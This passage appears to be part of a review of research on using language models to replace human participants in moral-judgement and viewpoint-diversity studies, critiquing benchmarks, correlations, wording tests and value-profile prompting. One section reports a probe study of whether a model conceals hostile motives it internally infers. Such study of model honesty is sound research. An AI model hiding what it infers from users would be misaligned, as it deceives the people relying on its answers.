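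Even a perfect count would not measure overlap, since two lists of eight criteria can have none in common. Hayati and colleagues compared the most frequent criteria words and found that GPT-4 shared 46% of them with people among agreeing opinions and 40% among disagreeing ones, while Llama 3 and Mixtral shared 26% to 30%. GPT-4's figures may be too high, because it also chose the words that summarised the human opinions. When disagreeing, people most often appealed to personal growth, whereas the models favoured freedom and autonomy. On their project page, Hayati and colleagues conclude that people and models have different perspectives on contentious topics, which is in tension with the claim of parity.

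The workers were also a narrow group. Of the 60 who wrote about social norms, 47 were white, 50 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all lived in one of five English-speaking countries. A broader panel would probably have raised considerations that neither the workers nor the models listed. Hayati and colleagues left whether the shares of views match those in a real population to future work.

### How much of the human range a list recovers

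Measuring the overlap between human and model viewpoints requires two numbers, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of human viewpoints that appear in the model's output. Validity is the share of the model's viewpoints that at least one person holds. If people raise six viewpoints and a model lists eight, four of which match, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/8. Listing more viewpoints can raise a model's coverage but usually lowers its validity.

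In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring both for prompted lists. They collected 1,039 short essays that the New York Times had invited for 195 debates, about five per debate. They asked five frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Minimax, to answer the same debate questions. In one condition, each model answered a question with as many essays as there had been human writers, all in a single reply, with instructions to vary the central claim as widely as possible. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

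When they weren't asked for variety, the models mostly repeated one another. Only 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. Asking for variety raised the models' share to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Gemini's list was therefore more varied than the human essays, but it included only 55% of the distinct human arguments, and Claude's included 50%. Gemini would have scored higher than people on a count of distinct views, the measure used in the comparison with crowd workers, despite missing nearly half of the human arguments.

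The models had similar validity, with between 48% and 60% of their varied arguments overlapping with something a human writer had said. Pooling all five models raised coverage of the human arguments to 73.9%. The combined set included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, four of the five models argued that hand washing saves lives. But only one argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and only one that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

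Recovering half of the human arguments may be a good result, because a second human panel would miss many of them too. About 65% of the writers made an argument that nobody else on a panel of about five had made. This suggests that a second panel of that size, drawn from the same pool of people, would recover perhaps 35% to 40% of the first panel's arguments, less than any of the models did. This estimate is rough, since editors tend to invite contributors who disagree with one another, and two such panels might overlap more. Many readers may also hold some of the models' "invalid" arguments, even though no contributor made them, because five essays can't cover everything people think.

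Direct comparisons with a second set of people are more reliable. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* maps human responses by meaning and measures how much of that range a model's responses cover. Across its open-ended tasks, models covered substantially less of one group's range than a second group of people did. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a later version of that framework, examines elements of narrative such as events and relationships, so the result may not apply to reasons for a moral verdict. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models in general already match the range of a human panel.

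The gap between people and models is wider for the reasons behind a view. Kim and colleagues compared essays that defended the same main argument and found that 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 22.9% for models asked to vary their answers. People tended to be concrete. One person writing about cybersecurity recommended complex passwords and frequent software patches, while a model wrote that breaches create "significant externalities". A researcher who used models to collect the reasons behind a disagreement, and not only its two sides, would lose much of that detail.

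### Whether people find their view in an ordinary answer

In the studies above, a model decides whether two opinions match. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put that question to the people who hold the opinions. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects, in three steps:

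1. Write down their own view.
2. Rate from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represent it.
3. Vote on whether they agree with at least ten other participants' statements.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, treating each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and its score is the share of viewpoints it covers. One question in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions. Of the four groups, one had 49 people who wanted strict rules, another had 8 who wanted none, and a third had 3 who wanted rules that took account of the economy. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the viewpoint of the group of 49, so it scored 0.25, although that group made up about 80% of the participants.

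The eight models averaged 0.39, while an answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models satisfied its holders, the score is 0.69, so no model's answer represented about three in ten viewpoints.

These scores come from models answering in their usual way, without being asked for multiple opinions, so they don't show how well prompted lists would do. The rating question is also demanding, since someone who finds their view fourth in a balanced list may not feel that the whole answer represents them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give several perspectives, therefore has its automated judge check whether at least one perspective in the answer matches the person's view. This is closer to what a researcher replacing annotators needs. Small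 groups also make the scores noisier. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm split them into as many as 19 groups, some of which may have had only one or two people.

Newer models have not clearly done better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored three of them on the 15 political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings people would give. Grok-4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, both within the original eight models' range of 0.22 to 0.36, while Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than all eight, at 0.19. The predictions are rough, with an average error of 0.66 points per rating, compared with 0.70 when each rating is predicted by averaging the same person's ratings of the other answers.

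*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. Models included fewer claims once the user had revealed their own belief, so leaving the researcher's opinion out of the prompt should help produce a wider list.

### Ways to widen the list

A general request for diversity may achieve little. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 opinion questions from chatbot users and measured how much the resulting opinions differed. Adding an instruction to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature. A one-sentence persona such as "You are an elementary school teacher" increased diversity about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation did not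 consistently increase diversity further, and it made the opinions of three models less diverse.

This need not contradict Kim and colleagues, who got more variety by asking for it. Their models wrote all the essays in one reply and could avoid repeating themselves, whereas Yao put the instruction in 20 separate requests, so the model wrote each answer without access to the others. Yao also found that asking a model for its other thoughts on the topic, in the same conversation, increased diversity in all seven models even without a persona, which supports the idea behind step-by-step recall.

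Several short personas also produced more kinds of opinion than a few detailed ones. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Random halves of the answers given without personas also differed by about 30%, so not all of the difference between groups comes from the personas. Yao measured the spread of opinions without comparing them with human ones, and warns that off-topic or implausible views could raise the score.

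## Studies that compare average moral ratings

Some psychologists only need to know how wrong people think an act is on average, rather than a list of viewpoints, and a model could supply that rating in seconds. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues tested this in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios range from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model rated each one from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

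Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and warned that a model can act as "only a single participant", since it tends to collapse many people's judgements into one. They also found cases where GPT-3.5 went wrong. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve two conflicting moral considerations.

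Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Most of the evaluations in these papers checked whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios.

### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

The calculation discards disagreement because the researcher first averages the human ratings of each scenario. An act that everyone rates 0 counts the same as one that splits people evenly between −4 and 4. Dillion and colleagues also report correlations above 0.93 for every gender and age group they checked. These correlations mainly show that the groups had similar averages, since a single set of model ratings could match them all.

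A high correlation doesn't require fine moral distinctions either. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports new human ratings for 30 of the scenarios. The 16 good acts averaged between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad ones between −3.5 and −2.0. A rule that gives every good act 3 and every bad act −3 correlates with these averages at 0.99, as high as any language model in the study. The full set of 464 probably contains more borderline acts, where this rule would do worse.

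Correlation also hides errors in the level of the ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 scenarios with those of 940 people. The correlations were high, but in 52 of the 60 scenarios the models' ratings clearly differed from the human average. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. That last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging many people's ratings produces values between the round numbers that a single answer tends to use.

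Agreement was weaker on survey questions about family values, which don't divide clearly into good and bad acts. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the average answer to 36 such questions in each of 32 countries. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60. The model couldn't have memorised the survey data, which came out after its training ended. The weaker agreement may partly reflect the range of countries, since the model's errors were smallest for the United States and largest for Japan.

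### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the high correlation would hold after small wording changes that alter the meaning. They rewrote each of the 30 scenarios, sometimes changing a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The researchers warned both the people and the models that some of the behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

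| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
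| Took a shortcut on → ran on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor → mosquito could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Between the two wordings, people's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign in none. The next table gives the correlations with human ratings and how far each set of ratings moved on average.

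| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated with people's ratings of the reworded ones at 0.54. A researcher who ignored the rewording and reused the old human ratings would therefore have done as well as either GPT model, whose correlations were around 0.5. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better, and Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments made no visible difference.

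The rewording also made people disagree more. The standard deviation of their ratings, roughly a typical rater's distance from the average, rose from 1.6 to 2.2 points across the 30 scenarios. It was above 2 for 23 of the reworded scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation was 0.3 or less for 21 of them and never above 0.6. On the elder's shave, for example, the human standard deviation was 2.26 and the model's was 0.17.

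However, the human figure comes from many people, while the model's comes from sending the same prompt ten times. That prompt asked for one rating and didn't mention how others might differ, so the model's small figure shows only that its answer hardly varied between runs.

Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of repetition with asking models directly about the spread of people's ratings. They sent each of 144 scenarios to four models 500 times. Separately, they asked the models what share of people would choose each point on the scale, or what the mean and standard deviation would be. Repetition was consistently among the weakest methods, as Meister and colleagues also found for opinion surveys. The best alternative depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it stated the shares, but Qwen 3 32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with means and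 standard deviations.

GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated with the actual values at 0.53, and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.35. The models therefore had some information about which acts people disagree on, which repeating the question didn't reveal. Even GPT-5's estimates left most of the variation in human disagreement unexplained.

### Whether models generalise by wording or by meaning

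Schröder and colleagues had predicted this failure from the way language models learn. A model trains on sequences of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Any system that learns from examples does best on new inputs that resemble its training examples. For a language model, they argue, two inputs resemble each other when they share most of their tokens, even if their meanings differ. "To shame him" and "to shave him" differ by one letter, so by this reasoning a model would respond to both as a story of humiliation. Psychologists need models that do well on unfamiliar inputs, because they run new studies to find out how people respond to situations that earlier studies didn't cover.

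Their own data support only part of this argument. If shared tokens decided the answer, none of the four models' ratings should have changed much between the two wordings, but Llama's and Centaur's changed about half as much as people's did. These two models' ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, and after correction for multiple tests neither figure differed significantly from the human 0.54. But their ratings often changed on different scenarios from people's, and a further regression test found a significant difference in the overall pattern.

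Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no efficient method can learn, from observations alone, to answer as people do on every possible input. The proof guarantees some failures but doesn't establish how often a psychologist would run into them.

In a direct reply in 2026, Dillion and colleagues put much of the blame on the scenarios. One of the reworded items reads "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and it is unclear what a sensible moral rating would be. New participants rated the reworded items as more confusing than the originals, with averages of 2.70 and 1.45. Dillion and colleagues then wrote new versions of 72 original scenarios, changing how much help or harm was done, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional, while keeping the stories coherent. The four models' ratings of these versions correlated with people's at 0.89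 to 0.95, and the average error was not significantly larger than on the originals.

On Schröder and colleagues' items, by contrast, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each item reduced the gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

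Confusion explains some of the failure, but probably not the clearest cases. Shaving a man, trapping rats and freeing people who are rightfully in prison don't seem confusing. The remaining gap of 0.44 is based on only 30 pairs, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a full point. The second adjustment is also questionable when the goal is to study disagreement, because it would discount errors that a model makes wherever people are divided. Dillion and colleagues concede that it can't rule out this kind of failure. In their data, each extra point of human standard deviation was associated with about 0.7 points more model error, even after adjusting for confusion. Some of this is noise in the human averages, but it suggests that models estimate the average worst for the acts people disagree about most.

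The two sets of rewrites also test different abilities. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words, whereas Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning, which gives a model more cues to the new meaning. The result from Dillion and colleagues is therefore good evidence that models can rate a new and coherent moral situation, but weaker evidence that their ratings respond to a change in a single word.

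Neither study settles how current models behave, since the newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on a model from 2026. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, so its failure to tell shaving from shaming is weak evidence about current models. The test is easy to repeat, and anyone planning to use synthetic ratings could first run a version of it on their own scenarios.

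*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) offers further evidence that models can generalise. It repeats three experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using close to 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a separate session, so the model couldn't adjust its answers to be consistent across conditions. The models reproduced patterns that contradict legal textbooks. For example, in their answers, a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie about another important fact. However, the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much they matter, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others.

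Models' answers can also change when a question is altered in ways that shouldn't matter. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the logic of the situation was the same. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that even formatting instructions can change a model's output dramatically. A model's average ratings may therefore be good for one version of a question but not for another.

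Schröder and colleagues propose checking a model against human answers in every new application. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, had already argued that human subjects are indispensable. Drawing on that work, Schröder and colleagues argue that a researcher who has to collect human data to check the model could simply use the human data. The objection is weaker when a small human sample can validate a much larger set of synthetic labels, but a typical psychology experiment has only a few scenarios.

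### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model can also match people's average moral verdict but attribute different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a published experiment about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The human participants, in two groups of 125 and 742, had each read one of the four versions and rated the physician's motives and moral character on six-point scales.

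Wu and Dreher gave the same task to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 200 times per version for each human sample, with personas that matched the sample's age, gender and share of students. Most models reproduced the broad human ranking, in which a physician who reports the fraud is rated above one who stays silent. Correlations with the human ratings of moral character were between 0.75 and 0.95, though each is based on only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 with the smaller human sample, but it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

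The motives matched less well. This table uses the smaller human sample and shows how the ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| What people and models rated | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanted to do their duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted an advantage for themselves | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
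| Wanted to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a physician who reported the fraud was more dutiful and more hostile, but no more eager to help others. All five models rated that physician as more eager to help. Across all versions, they rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove the difference in which motives people and models associate with reporting. The more hostile people thought the physician was, the less favourably they judged his or her character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

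The personas had little effect on the models' ratings. A 16-year difference in a persona's age changed a model's ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Participants in the larger human sample were older on average than those in the smaller one, and had read that the events came to light some time afterwards. They attributed 0.34 points less duty to the physician, whereas the models' ratings differed by no more than 0.07 points between the two sets of instructions and personas.

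This is weaker evidence against personas than it may appear. The researchers also recruited the two human samples differently, and the published data don't show how much age or gender mattered among the human raters, so the models' ratings may have been accurate in varying little with age. Wu and Dreher didn't preregister their analyses and studied only one story.

### Whether models conceal hostile motives or fail to infer them

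A model might infer a hostile motive but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because its training discouraged unkind remarks about whistleblowers. If so, a better prompt might recover it. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested this explanation in two preregistered studies of Gemma 4 12B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect.

The pattern persisted in newer models. When the physician reported the fraud, Gemma rated the wish to help 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models tested in October 2026 (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) also rated the wish to help higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and the wish to harm lower, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

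Wu and Shi looked inside Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They wrote four versions of 70 everyday events, each version stating a different motive, and trained one probe per motive. They then applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating. On the scale below, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. The figures are for a physician who reported the fraud inside the hospital.

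| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

For self-interest and harm, the rating didn't differ significantly from the internal reading, so Gemma doesn't seem to represent a more hostile interpretation than its ratings show. For duty and helping, the ratings were well above what the probes detected. The probes could detect malice, since their reading rose to about 1 when the story said outright that the physician wanted to harm the colleague. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, and Wu and Shi could examine only this one fairly small model.

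They also tried to correct the ratings by changing Gemma's internal activity. They added the average difference in activity between texts with opposite motives. Adjusting for each motive brought its rating to the human level but also moved the other ratings, and no single adjustment reproduced the human profile. For instance, strengthening the wish to harm also raised the rating for helping, which was already too high.

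Wu and Shi compared Gemma's free-text answers with those of 201 people in an earlier study, who had explained why an insurance employee reported misleading advice by colleagues or kept quiet about it. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of the people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times per version, and at most 1% of its completions mentioned such a motive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified all the answers without labels showing which came from people. Its classifications of the human answers correlated at 0.91 with those of the original researchers.

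When the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's completions mentioned a hostile motive. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the figure was between 0% and 7%. Gemma can produce the hostile interpretation, which about one person in eight offered unprompted, but it rarely does unless the story supplies a reason. Adding a grudge changes the story, and a researcher would already have to know that some people suspect hostility. Asking Gemma to list several possible motives might work better, but Wu and Shi didn't try that.

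## The spread of moral verdicts, and prompts that supply human values

Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who called an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did, across 1,618 moral dilemmas. The best models differed from the human share by 23 to 25 percentage points on average, hardly better than predicting a 50–50 split every time. Adding values taken from human explanations to the prompt reduced the gap to 8 points on the original dilemmas and 11 on new ones.

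### From forum posts to dilemmas

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts made on r/AmITheAsshole between July and December 2024 and 684,360 direct replies to them. Each reply contains a verdict and a reason. The posts were newer than the training data of the GPT models the team tested, but similar posts had been public for years, so a model could have learned the habits of the forum's users.

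Models also tended to side with the person telling the story. On a divergence measure where 0 is a perfect match, they scored 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator and over 0.35 when more than 90% were against. To reduce both problems, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell every post as a neutral story without the forum's language. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling still resembled a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. With these retellings, the two scores were 0.12 and 0.14.

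The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. Russo and colleagues define consensus as the share of people who gave the more common verdict. The dataset has 323 or 324 dilemmas in each of five consensus ranges, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

People judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. To check that the two matched, Russo and colleagues had 100 people answer questions about one version or the other, such as who the narrator was. Readers of the retellings gave the most common answer among readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time. But the prompt asks the model to judge "the main actor", who isn't always obvious. In one published example, a woman hurt in a car accident can't keep the house tidy, and her husband criticizes the mess, withholds money and threatens to leave. A model that judged the husband would give the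 opposite verdict from one that judged the wife. Confusion about whom to judge may explain some of the measured gap.

The two versions of the paper also differ on the verdicts. In the 2025 version by Russo and colleagues, 63% of the verdicts are "not the asshole" and 27% are "you're the asshole", while the 2026 version reverses the figures. The 2025 version also reports that models usually chose "acceptable" for divisive dilemmas, but it's hard to say how lenient that is without knowing which way people leaned.

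### The gap for plain prompts, personas and a panel of models

The plain prompt told the model to be "an impartial moral evaluator" and asked for a verdict with a short explanation, without mentioning that people might disagree. Russo and colleagues sent this prompt to ten models once per human verdict, at two temperatures. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
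|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | 29 | 22 |
| o1 | 29 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 30 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 25 |
| Personas with inferred age, gender and politics | 33 | 27 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 34 | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 29 |
| Five other models | 34 to 38 | 31 to 34 |

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its share of "acceptable" answers is close to 0% or 100%. The higher temperature helped every method because it made the shares less extreme.

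Russo and colleagues used personas to test whether the gap exists because Reddit users differ from the population a model imitates by default. In one version, they drew an age and gender for each call to the model from those that users had disclosed. In the other, they estimated each commenter's age, gender and politics from the other forums where that person had posted. Neither version outperformed the GPT models without personas.

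The panel divides the calls among different models and pools their verdicts. It did best, but beat o1 alone by only one point. Pooling probably helps because, even when each model repeats a single verdict across calls, the models don't all repeat the same one.

The gap grew as people became more divided, reaching about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models where consensus was near 50%. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

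Two very simple predictions serve as baselines for these numbers. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other always predicts a 50–50 split. Their average gaps can be calculated from the consensus ranges, assuming that dilemmas are spread evenly within each range.

| People who agree | Gap if always the majority verdict | Gap if always a 50–50 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45 | 5 |
| 60–70% | 35 | 15 |
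| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 15 | 35 |
| 90–100% | 5 | 45 |
| All dilemmas | 25 | 25 |

Both predictions are off by 25 points overall, and a researcher can make the second without reading the story, so the panel's error of 22 points is a poor result. These models all came out by early 2025, and newer ones may do better with the same prompt.

### A narrower set of values in the explanations

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They ran all the explanations through Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that extracts moral values from text. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". A clustering program sorted these into 73 groups, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the groups, and five research assistants reorganised them. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values.

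| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Top ten values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

People and models shared nine of their top ten values, but the models relied much more heavily on the common values than people did and neglected others, such as inclusivity, convenience and communication.

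The difference is smaller within a single dilemma. Russo and colleagues measured the entropy of the values that came up in each dilemma, scaled so that 1 means all 60 values came up equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. A model's explanations for one story were somewhat narrower than people's. It also gave similar explanations for very different stories, which is why ten values dominate its total. The models were told to be concise and the Reddit users were not, which may have contributed.

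### Dynamic Moral Profiling, step by step

If models repeat a few values because nothing in the prompt suggests others, supplying a different set of values each time might spread out their verdicts. Russo and colleagues' version of this idea, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has five steps.

1. Calculate how often each of the 60 values appears across all the human explanations. Call these overall shares G₀.
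2. For each topic, draw a new set of shares, Gₜ, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG₀. This is a probability distribution whose draws are lists of shares that add up to 1. The number α controls how closely the draws follow G₀, and Russo and colleagues set it to 10.
3. For each human verdict on a dilemma, draw a few values at random from the shares for its topic. Keep the most prominent ones, for example the top three, and scale their weights to add up to 1.
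4. Put this profile in the prompt, and tell the model that the profile should entirely guide its judgement.
5. Collect the verdicts and compare the share of "acceptable" with the human share.

The man who refuses to lend his brother money for rent is in a family dispute. The value shares for such disputes might be 12% autonomy, 9% family, 8% responsibility and 6% compassion, with the rest spread over other values. Six random draws for the first simulated rater might give autonomy three times, responsibility twice and honesty once, which makes a profile of 0.50 autonomy, 0.33 responsibility and 0.17 honesty. With that profile, the model might accept the refusal because the brother broke his promise. The second rater's draws might give family three times, compassion twice and autonomy once, and the model might object. If six profiles in ten lead to "acceptable", the model matches the human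 60–40 split.

The profiles contain no verdicts and don't depend on the details of the story. The method can still produce a different split of verdicts for each dilemma, because the values conflict in some stories and not in others. For example, nearly any profile should lead a model to condemn a man who steals his brother's rent money.

It is unclear how far the second step adapts a profile to its topic. For a value with overall share g, the standard deviation of its share in a draw is √(g(1 − g)/(α + 1)). Autonomy has an overall share of 5.5%, so with α = 10 its share for a topic has a standard deviation of about 6.9 percentage points, which is more than the share itself. The formula doesn't use any information about the topic. Russo and colleagues write that they "fit" the distribution to each topic, which would normally mean adding the topic's own counts of values. But a few hundred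 counts would outweigh a starting assumption equivalent to only ten, so α would barely matter, and in their tests it mattered a lot. The profiles may therefore reflect the values people raise in general, plus random variation, more than the values people raise about each topic.

### How much of the improvement is real

With these profiles, the average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5.

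Russo and colleagues estimated the overall shares from all the human explanations, including those for the dilemmas they used as a test. This overlap probably matters little, since each dilemma has only about 32 of the 51,776 explanations. The choice of α is a bigger problem, because they tried five settings, apparently on the same dilemmas, and the 8-point gap appears at only one of them.

| α | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
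|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap (points) | 18.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

A fairer estimate comes from 300 further dilemmas from the forum that were not used to build the list of values. On these, the gap was 24 points for the panel and 11 with the profiles, so most of the improvement remains.

The 5-point error on divided dilemmas is much less impressive than it sounds, because predicting a 50–50 split where 50% to 60% of people agree would also be off by about 5 points on average. A method could reach that figure by making the model's verdicts random, without using any information about why people disagree. The error also seems too low for 32 separate answers. Even if each answer had exactly the right probability of being "acceptable", chance alone would put the share off by about 7 points on average. Averaging several runs before the comparison could explain the low figure,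 and Russo and colleagues did run the α test with ten random seeds.

Coin flips can't explain the overall result, because a 50–50 prediction is off by 45 points when 95% of people agree. To get an average gap of 8 or 11 points, the model has to give nearly unanimous verdicts on some dilemmas and divided ones on others.

A tougher comparison is a rule that always predicts a 75–25 split in favour of the majority's verdict. It would be off by 20 points at both extremes but only 12.5 on average. The rule has an unfair advantage because it requires knowing which verdict most people gave. If the 300 new dilemmas covered the consensus range as evenly as the originals, Dynamic Moral Profiling did slightly better without that knowledge. A practical version of the rule could take a model's usual verdict and assume that a quarter of people disagree. Russo and colleagues did not test this, so it remains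 uncertain how much of the gain comes from the human values and how much from making the model less one-sided.

In a useful control, they built profiles the same way from the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that includes care, fairness, loyalty and authority. These profiles did not improve on the earlier methods, so adding arbitrary values to the prompt isn't enough. But six broad categories also produce much less variety than 60 specific values. Keeping the 60 values and shuffling their shares would better test whether the human frequencies matter.

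The explanations became more varied too. The ten most common values went from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, and the average entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Some of this added variety is automatic, because a model told to follow a list of values will probably mention them.

Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into one explanation for users who see only a single reply. In a test with 100 people, each comparing five pairs of explanations, the merged ones scored 4.46 out of 7 for reflecting several reasonable perspectives, compared with 4.11 for ordinary ones. People preferred the merged explanations overall in only 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report that preference as statistically significant, but in 500 comparisons a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

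Before the method can replace any human data, it needs explanations written by people from which to estimate the values. Thousands of people had already written these for free on Reddit, but a researcher studying another kind of judgement might have to pay for them. The test on new dilemmas suggests that one collection of explanations can serve for later items from the same source. However, all the dilemmas came from one English-speaking forum, so it is unknown whether the same shares would work for other populations or questions.

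### Writing a value profile from a rater's past answers

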